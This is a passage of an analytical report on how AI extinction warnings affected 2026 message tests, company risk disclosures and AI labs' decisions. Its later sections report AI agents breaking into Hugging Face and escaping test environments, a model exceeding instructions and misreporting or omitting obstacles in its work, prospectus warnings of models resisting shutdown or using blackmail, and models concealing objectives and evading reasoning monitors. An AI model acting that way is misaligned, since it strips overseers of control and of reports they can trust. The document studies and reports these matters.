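This method ranks messages well but doesn't measure their strength well, because one theme must come last even if all six work, and there was no control group that saw no message. With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can also matter a lot. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Unlucky wording could have hurt existential risk in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues think that themes mattered more than wording.

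The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial in which researchers randomly showed people different online advertisements for talks by the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Members of earlier focus groups had said they preferred polite requests, but the advertisements that urged people to act did better.

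Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages with three ideas from psychology. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

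Their data fit the third idea much better than the first. If people avoided thoughts of death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done as badly as those about extinction, but they did better than messages about inequality and mental health. The AI story that drew the most interest in the Google searches they examined was also about death. In August 2025, searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Parents have probably never imagined a takeover by machines, but they can easily imagine losing a child as Raine's parents did.

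Older voters and Trump supporters responded best to the messages about weapons. SB 53 covers AI help with such weapons, so a politician could promote a similar law to voters, especially these groups, without mentioning extinction.

### Message tests in 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues called for controlled studies, and Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, had already planned one. It described the design in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an appeal for money on the funding site Manifund. The group would randomly assign people to read about different harms from AI, then record what they said they would do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition. It wanted results that campaigners could use immediately, but warned that messages that work in an experiment might fail outside it.

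Social Change Lab ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, more than a quarter of whom had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Human extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index of willingness to act on which environmental harm scored 100. This randomised evidence supports the claim that extinction is a poor message for mobilising people. The studies agree less about what works better, since job losses scored a middling 58 in this trial. Trippenbach and colleagues tested no environmental messages, so they could not compare their top-scoring message with environmental harm.

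American focus groups that summer suggest that extinction messages may fail partly because they lack an example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups, in which liberals and conservatives turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In the July round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

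For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Danger that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them, including to conservatives. Rishi Sunak had cited the executives' warnings as a reason to act in 2023, but American conservatives in 2026 wanted to see an actual incident first.

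Engagious did not assign people at random to hear about the executives or the break-in, so these rounds were not an experiment. It also changed other parts of the script. For instance, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber and admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. News coverage in the weeks between rounds may also have mattered. Still, the result is consistent with Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation of why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved public opinion. They argue that it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, but it was a first real case of a danger that had been abstract.

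Other evidence from 2026 shows that people do not simply reject the idea of a dangerous superintelligence. In a March poll of 1,004 likely voters for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a campaign statement, 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence for the time being, and 73% wanted to protect children from manipulative AI. This four-point gap is much smaller than the message tests would suggest. However, agreeing with a pollster commits people to nothing, while the message tests were about what would make people act.

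*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, the median estimate of existential risk from AI among 89 participants was 70%. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this came from the event and how much from the kind of people who attend one.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is harder to reconcile with the view that extinction warnings get little response, because his message spread very widely. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and thinks the difference lay in the message's reach and the political moment rather than in the argument. Coxon also spoke two months after the break-in at Hugging Face,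 so his audience may already have had an example in mind. However, sharing a post takes much less effort than pressing a legislator for a law.

Trippenbach and colleagues want rules to prevent catastrophe, and they hope to get them indirectly. A campaign about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory safety tests and independent audits, which would also help against larger dangers. They concede that it might lead only to age limits. Engagious found some support for the more hopeful outcome. Its participants favoured all six measures it proposed, including government tests, incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds outside focus groups, a legislator could win public support for a law on the most powerful AI models without persuading anyone that extinction is likely.

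## What companies tell investors

A company can be taken to court for misleading its investors, but it faces no penalty for exaggerating its fears to a pollster. Every public company in the United States has to file an annual report, called a Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The report's "Risk Factors" section has to describe the most significant risks to the company or its shares. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has to include a similar list in its prospectus, which is part of a filing called an S-1.

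### Why companies list so many risks

If a company's filings leave out a danger that later damages it, shareholders may sue and argue that managers hid it. Listing a danger that never materialises does the company little harm. False or incomplete filings can also lead to action by the SEC or even criminal charges, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025). Lawyers therefore tend to include anything plausible. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) describes the drafting of risk factors as "inherently defensive".

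Lawyers can also read every competitor's risk factors for free on the SEC's website. Once several banks have warned about AI, a bank that hasn't will find the omission harder to defend, so its lawyers have good reason to borrow the others' wording. A warning can spread through an industry this way without any director becoming more worried.

Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to leave out information, because future plaintiffs could quote a company's description of a flaw in its own AI product. So the risk factors probably overstate how many companies worry about AI in general and understate what companies know about their own systems.

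### From 12% to 83%

In 2023, 12% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, named AI as a material risk, meaning one that could matter to investors. The share rose to 58% in 2024 and 72% by mid-August 2025, according to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025). The Conference Board put the share for all of 2025 at 83%. "AI" here includes robotics and automation as well as chatbots.

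The overall trend is clear, but the last increase is hard to explain. Eleven percentage points is about 55 companies, and most large companies file their annual reports in the first months of the year. Either nearly all the companies that filed in the autumn mentioned AI, or the Conference Board counted differently the second time.

The timing fits several causes. ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 both arrived shortly before the steepest part of the rise. The SEC was also pressing companies to be more precise about AI, and had repeatedly warned them against "AI-washing", or making exaggerated claims about it. Earlier research found that companies wrote more about the risk of hacking after the SEC issued guidance on it.

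The kinds of risk that companies named are more informative, because if warnings of catastrophe caused the increase, some of the new disclosures should be about catastrophe. The Conference Board's August 2025 count, *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, found that 38% of companies named damage to reputation, the most common concern. Forty-five companies cited the risk that AI projects would not deliver the promised benefits, 42 cited errors or inappropriate responses in products that customers use, and 24 cited mishandling of private data. Forty-one said that changing regulation made it hard to plan.

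Cybersecurity came second, at 20%. Forty companies expected AI to make attacks larger or more sophisticated, the concern closest to the warnings. But the share that named cybersecurity was unchanged from 2024, while the total rose by 14 points.

Banks, insurers and other financial companies account for much of the growth. The number of them that named AI as a risk rose from 14 in 2023 to 63 in 2025. In health care, the number rose from 5 to 47. These industries handle sensitive data under strict rules, so they had reasons to write about AI that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

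In 2025, 36% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, gave AI its own risk factor instead of mentioning it in a passage about something else, up from 14% a year earlier, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The new passages covered much the same subjects as the old ones, such as regulation, cyberattacks, disrupted operations and reputation.

Boards have added few people who could judge any of this. The Conference Board also found that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. A large American company typically has about 11 directors, so there are roughly three such experts for every ten boards.

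| What company filings show | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 companies that name AI as a risk | 12% (2023) | 83% (2025) |
| Fortune 100 companies with a separate AI risk factor | 14% (2024) | 36% (2025) |
| S&P 500 directors with technology expertise | 20% (2021) | 51% (2025) |
| S&P 500 directors with cybersecurity expertise | 15% (2021) | 27% (2025) |
| S&P 500 directors with AI expertise | 1.5% (2021) | 2.7% (2025) |

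Some directors whom companies list as technology experts may know a lot about AI, so the last row probably understates what boards know. Boards have assigned someone to oversee AI more often than they have recruited a specialist. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Boards Increasingly Tout AI Expertise* (2025) reported that corporate boards had tripled their AI oversight assignments. Only 21% of the executives in a Conference Board survey said their company planned to appoint new directors with AI or technology expertise.

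### How specific the disclosures are

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University looked beyond the largest companies. They collected more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024, and searched them for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "AGI". To check the search, they read 385 of the matches and found only two that were not about AI.

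The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Most reports on 2024 came out in early 2025, so the 43% should be compared with the Conference Board's 72%. Large companies were clearly more likely to mention AI. The average company wrote only 2.7 sentences about it. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Some of them may fear AI used by competitors or hackers, but the same pattern would appear if companies copied each other's risk factors.

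To find out what the sentences were about, the researchers read the 2024 risk factors of 50 companies. They chose the ten largest technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. Two researchers independently labelled 444 sentences. They agreed on 82% to 95.5% of the labels, depending on the category, and settled the rest by discussion.

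The companies most often mentioned legal risks, followed by competitive ones such as falling behind in AI or spending too much on it. They also mentioned harms to society, above all cyberattacks and fraud. Baker Hughes, which sells equipment to oil and gas producers, expected cyberattacks to become more frequent as criminals adopted AI.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found vague, hypothetical language in all three groups, though they did not measure how much of the text it made up. Meta, for instance, told investors that there were "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and that AI might not benefit the business. Investors could not learn from this what Meta thought would go wrong. The largest technology companies tended to blame possible harm on outsiders who misuse their models, and rarely on how they had built those models.

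### Extinction in ordinary annual reports

Nobody seems to have counted how many annual reports mention extinction or loss of control. The closest evidence is from the same 50 companies. The researchers sorted harms to society using the AI Risk Repository's classification, which has a category for dangerous capabilities such as deception, building weapons and self-copying. None of the companies mentioned such capabilities, not even Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta or Nvidia.

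Even if up to about 6% of companies made such a disclosure, a random sample of 50 could plausibly include none of them. But the researchers deliberately included the companies closest to frontier AI, which should have made a disclosure easier to find. By the spring of 2025, two years after the extinction statement, the warnings had probably changed very little of what ordinary companies told investors.

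The companies' executives may still have taken the danger seriously. Companies have to disclose what could harm them in particular, and the end of humanity would harm everyone. None of the 50 companies mentioned AI displacing workers, but in the Conference Board's survey of 130 executives, most of them from American public companies, 75% expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years. The two groups differ, but the gap suggests that executives expect things that their lawyers see no reason to disclose under this rule.

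These reports also predate the break-ins of July 2026. Most companies will publish their annual reports for that year in early 2027, and those will show whether the incidents led them to say more than they usually do about hackers.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. Lawyers had expected it to be awkward to draft. A month and a half earlier, soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had asked how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would describe the end of civilisation as a risk factor.

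Anthropic's lawyers devoted 93 of the document's 335 pages to risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. The company wrote that, without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It thought the danger was greatest if people misused or weaponised the systems, or gave them a lot of autonomy.

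Anthropic also warned that its own models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company increasingly relies on Claude to write its code and do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment and pass its flaws on to later models. New models might also arrive faster than the company could evaluate them.

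Anthropic listed its own warnings as a business risk too. It told investors that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The government might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse when awarding contracts and deciding its staff's visas. Anthropic did not name President Trump, who had attacked Amodei online the month before. It said it expected to keep speaking out about AI policy. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* called politics the listed risk most likely to cause trouble soon.

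This passage counts against the theory that the warnings are advertising, because companies do not usually expect their advertisements to get them investigated. But a company drafting defensively would include the passage even if the warnings had brought in more business than they drove away. Anthropic does court business customers by emphasising safety.

Anthropic's worst conflict with the government was over its refusal to allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, again not over extinction. In February 2026, after the refusal, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the technology. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

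### Unusual candour, or understatement?

In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Fortune's Nolan (2026) called the prospectus's risk factors "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company preparing to go public. She noted that Anthropic acknowledged concern about catastrophe even "within our organization". The company also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. These disclosures are much more specific than Meta's sentence about "significant risks", and a competitor or a plaintiff could easily use them against Anthropic.

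The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the filing on his blog, thezvi. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", and that it treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. In his view, the company played down the danger "quite a lot" because it wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. Anthropic warned that using AI to improve AI might advance faster than its safeguards. Mowshowitz pointed out that its business plan depends on this process, and that it told investors it would lose to rivals if the process failed.

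The wording partly supports Mowshowitz. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the filing, Anthropic wrote that researchers and policymakers had warned of catastrophic consequences or a threat to humanity's existence. The company described other people's fears as well as its own. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Investors cannot infer such an estimate from the word "could", which companies use in risk factors for everything from the remote to the likely.

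Anthropic was candid compared with other companies that have sold shares, as Nolan says, but Mowshowitz is also right that the prospectus is mild compared with what the company's leaders say elsewhere. The prospectus is mild partly because risk factors are meant to tell investors how they might lose money. Anthropic explained that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could lead to "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", public backlash and sweeping regulation. The victims matter in this passage mainly because of what regulators would do next. The passage also shows that Anthropic expects governments to act after incidents.

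The wording of a company's risk section is better evidence of its openness about catastrophe than the section's length. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business and went public in June 2026, devoted 38 of its filing's more than 250 pages to risks, or at most 15%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's. But Anthropic could have filled its extra pages with lawsuits, computing contracts and its unusual ownership structure, so the difference doesn't show that it was more open about catastrophe.

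OpenAI would be a better comparison, because it also builds frontier models and its chief executive also signed the extinction statement. But it filed confidentially for its own share sale in June 2026, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reported, so its risk factors were not public.

The warnings probably influenced Anthropic's prospectus. Its chief executive and senior researchers had talked publicly about extinction, some of them only weeks earlier. If the lawyers had left the subject out, any shareholder who later sued could have quoted the company's own staff. A developer with identical models, but whose employees had said less in public, might have needed only a paragraph on "unforeseen behaviour". If OpenAI's lawyers describe existential risk in similar words, they may believe in the risk or may be following Anthropic's filing.

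### What investors did with the information

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the disclosures. Its IPO raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, passing SpaceX's $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that the shares rose more than 34% on their first day, valuing the company at around $2 trillion.

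Investors who bought into Anthropic did not necessarily reject the warnings. Mowshowitz remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. Every other investment would do equally badly, so someone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction has no financial reason to pay less for Anthropic in particular. The price should reflect smaller disasters that would hurt Anthropic more than other companies, such as an incident that led to a ban on its products. Buyers evidently thought the likely profits outweighed those risks.

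On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as less ambitious. He thought Anthropic would let in outside evaluators even if no other company did, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

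### Shareholder proposals and insurance

Shareholders who want more than a list of risks can propose a resolution at the annual meeting. These votes are usually advisory, but a large minority can embarrass a board. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines for it. The proposal got 37.5% of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix got about 43%. Both results were high for proposals that management opposed, but the proposals were mainly about workers, discrimination and transparency, so investors could support them without having any view about superintelligence.

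Such pressure is less likely to succeed at some companies that build frontier models. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. A proposal on catastrophic risk could therefore fail even if every outside shareholder voted for it.

Insurers have gone further than most shareholders, because they can refuse to pay. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to business liability policies. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, wrote the clauses. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes.

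An insurance exclusion is better evidence of real concern than a risk factor, because an insurer gives up income when it refuses coverage. But insurers are mostly concerned about ordinary claims, such as those over a chatbot that defames someone or gives a customer false information, and don't need to exclude human extinction, which would leave nobody to make a claim. They have little past data for pricing the ordinary claims, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of them at once.

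Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident might cause losses too large for any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" to cover. Such an incident could fall far short of human extinction and still easily exceed the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. Any losses that insurers don't cover will fall on Anthropic's shareholders until the company's money runs out, and then on the victims or the government.

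## Decisions inside AI companies

A developer loses time and money when it stops a training run or withholds a product. Such decisions are therefore better evidence of what a company's leaders believe than a statement to investors about extinction, which Anthropic could make without losing much. Only a few of these decisions are well documented. Companies rarely publish board minutes, so most of what outsiders know comes from the people who made the decisions and want to look good. If a company considered a pause and rejected it, outsiders usually don't hear about it.

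### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a short prompt into several convincing paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. This fear was a forecast, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet been able to misuse the model.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and published their own copy of the full model. The lack of evidence may mean that the forecast of misuse was wrong, or that the delay gave people time to prepare. The copy makes the second explanation less likely, since anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could have downloaded it in August.

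Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 for publicity. The announcement did attract publicity, and a month later OpenAI set up a for-profit company. It also kept withholding models after the worry about GPT-2 had passed. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a service, saying this would limit misuse and help pay for research. It did not release another large language model for the public to download until August 2025. By then safety and profit had both favoured this policy for years, so it is poor evidence of which mattered more.

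### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but giving no details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Many journalists described the episode as a fight between directors who feared AI and an executive who wanted to move quickly. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board in a letter about a discovery that might threaten humanity, but The Verge cited a person who said the board had never received one. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of those five days, said the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

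Later accounts mostly support Shear. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the previous board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In a 2025 deposition, the former director Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He said that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati.

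Safety was still part of the dispute. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Her account and the WilmerHale summary can both be true, because directors may lose trust in someone who misleads them about safety even if they don't think any particular product is dangerous. Each account comes from one side of the dispute, Toner's from the side that lost and the summary from the side that won.

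No forecast or new model seems to have triggered the OpenAI board's vote to dismiss Sam Altman. Older fears of AI helped make the vote possible, because OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit board in charge so that investors could not decide what happened to AGI. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The employees who demanded his return may have admired him, but they were also waiting for a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

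### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and tried to protect its mission with a different structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. After reading the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He considers it a good governance body but not one for AI safety.

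Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an attempt to turn warnings into decisions. It sorted models into safety levels, based on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each higher level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The policy changed how Anthropic released the model but did not require the company to pause training.

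In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause, which it had kept in place for about two and a half years and never used. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors carried on. His argument matches Jacob Coxon's explanation of why Anthropic builds AI, but a company that simply didn't want to lose customers would say the same thing.

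Anthropic's leaders do not seem to have become less worried in that time, since Amodei kept issuing warnings. They apparently still believed in the danger when they withdrew their promise to stop. A promise that binds only one company is hard to keep if its leaders think a rival will take the company's place.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. They also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Researchers took about a week to notice, according to 杨's article *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company already had tools for monitoring what its models intended to do, but had underestimated this system and had not used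 them in the test.

OpenAI then made a series of halts, some overlapping. Several involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score for each attempt.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use the internet (July) | The break-in at Hugging Face | Some resumed fairly quickly, others only after changes |
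| Work on its next model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security rules (7 August) | Its own tests of Astra | OpenAI judged Astra safe to release on 1 September |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release (announced 18 August) | The break-in, the tests of Astra and fast internal progress | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (announced 18 August) | The same | Restarted on 28 August |
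| Training of its most capable models (September) | A research model had gained limited internet access | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | In tests, the model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Anthropic made similar but less extensive cuts. After finding that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It announced this on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause came six months after Anthropic had dropped its general promise to suspend training.

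OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the halts caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools. If it detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

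OpenAI's policy newsletter *Pacing our model development* called for changes to California's SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI had just started doing something similar itself. It may have hoped to place a similar burden on its rivals, a motive like the one a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues. But it might equally have thought that the monitoring was necessary and that every developer should do it.

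OpenAI does not seem to have lost investors' support. It was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in its previous round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Altman did postpone OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. According to MyJoyOnline, he called it an "ill-advised moment" because of "everything happening with safety" and suggested 2027 instead. Caution about AI could explain the delay, but so could the difficulty of selling shares during a scandal.

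### How long the caution lasted

OpenAI came closest to sacrificing revenue for safety when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). These defects also matter commercially, because a business that gives an agent access to its accounts will not want one that oversteps its instructions and then conceals it. OpenAI might therefore have withheld the model even if nobody there feared a catastrophe.

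Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived seven weeks later, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI charged developers 20% less for it than for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also tightened the limits on cybersecurity help and admitted that this made the new model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work. The company was evidently still willing to give up some usefulness for safety, but not to miss another launch.

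OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported on its work, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same fault to some degree. According to the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on his blog thezvi, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to "omit known obstacles" when it reported on its work. The fault may have been milder than in GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard. Outsiders can't tell which without comparable scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

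GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI had relied heavily on such monitors since August. Mowshowitz expects these monitors to become nearly useless where they matter most, but he thinks that for now they could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

The security changes have lasted longer than the pauses. OpenAI barred its models from the internet before resuming training in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its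 monitors noticing.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI's two main training pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total, about a seventh of the six months that the 2023 pause letter requested. The first pause covered only some of the company's training.

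### Forecasts or incidents?

OpenAI gave different explanations for its August pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. 杨 recounts that Altman said no single event had prompted the decision. Altman pointed to signs of misalignment that had accumulated while capabilities grew faster than expected, and added that the pause did not mean a catastrophe was imminent. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote more simply in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. A company has a reason to prefer Altman's version, because it makes the pause look like foresight rather than an emergency repair.

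The sequence of events suggests that the break-in strongly influenced OpenAI's decisions. The company stopped some research runs immediately afterward, and stopped training again in September after another model escaped. People had warned for years that a model might escape a test, and OpenAI already had monitoring tools that might have caught an escape, but it used them on this kind of test only after one had happened.

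Forecasts more plausibly influenced the slowdown of Astra itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the announcement of 7 August to internal tests and expert assessments, which had led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that this safety framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

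Most of the framework dates from 2023. It describes a hypothetical model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help, and specifies what to do if one appeared. Three years later, a test result suggested that one had, and the company followed the rule. The warning influenced the decision because someone had turned it into a rule before the model was worth a lot of money.

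Even so, the incident may have affected how OpenAI applied the rule. "Cannot rule out" is a judgement, and people who had just underestimated one model were probably more willing to assume the worst about the next. Pachocki also said that some of the new protections went beyond what the framework required, so the framework can't be the reason for all of them.

Anthropic's leaders believed in the danger in both February and August, but they made different decisions. In February, with no known break-in by its models, the company withdrew its promise to pause. In August, after several break-ins, it paused some of its training. This suggests that the incidents made the difference. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic's models had become more capable by August and a partial suspension is a smaller sacrifice than the full stop it had once promised.

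The most publicised warnings of 2026, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, came in September, too late to cause the August pauses. They could have influenced the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of that month. Altman had just joined the call for a slower pace, and releasing a model that his own testers had found deceptive would have embarrassed him.

These cases are a small and unusual selection. If Google or xAI discussed a pause in 2026 and decided against it, that would be evidence against the influence of both forecasts and incidents, but there may be no public record of the decision. The minutes of the meetings before 7 August would show whether OpenAI's leaders talked more about the test results or about Hugging Face.

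### Customers and rivals

Warnings can also influence decisions at other companies, though not always in the way the speaker wanted. George Arison, the chief executive of Grindr, told some of his engineers to stop using Anthropic's technology. He told the BBC that relying on a business that made such public statements would be "irresponsible" towards his shareholders, and he called the comments by Coxon and others "dangerous". His instruction is evidence that warnings can lose a company business, which counts against the theory that they are advertising. But one customer is very little compared with the record sum that Anthropic raised from investors two months later.

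Jensen Huang of Nvidia told investors in San Francisco that Coxon's claims were untrue, according to several people who were there. Nvidia had just announced that it would buy Hugging Face. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, was also sceptical. AI agents had broken into his company two months earlier, but he still compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking "your AC guy about climate change". After Amodei published his essay, however, Delangue offered to help with its proposals.

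Other executives at the conference paid the warnings little attention. MyJoyOnline quotes the head of the chip company d-Matrix answering "No" when asked whether he feared the world might be coming to an end. One investor said his main question about Anthropic was whether it was profitable.

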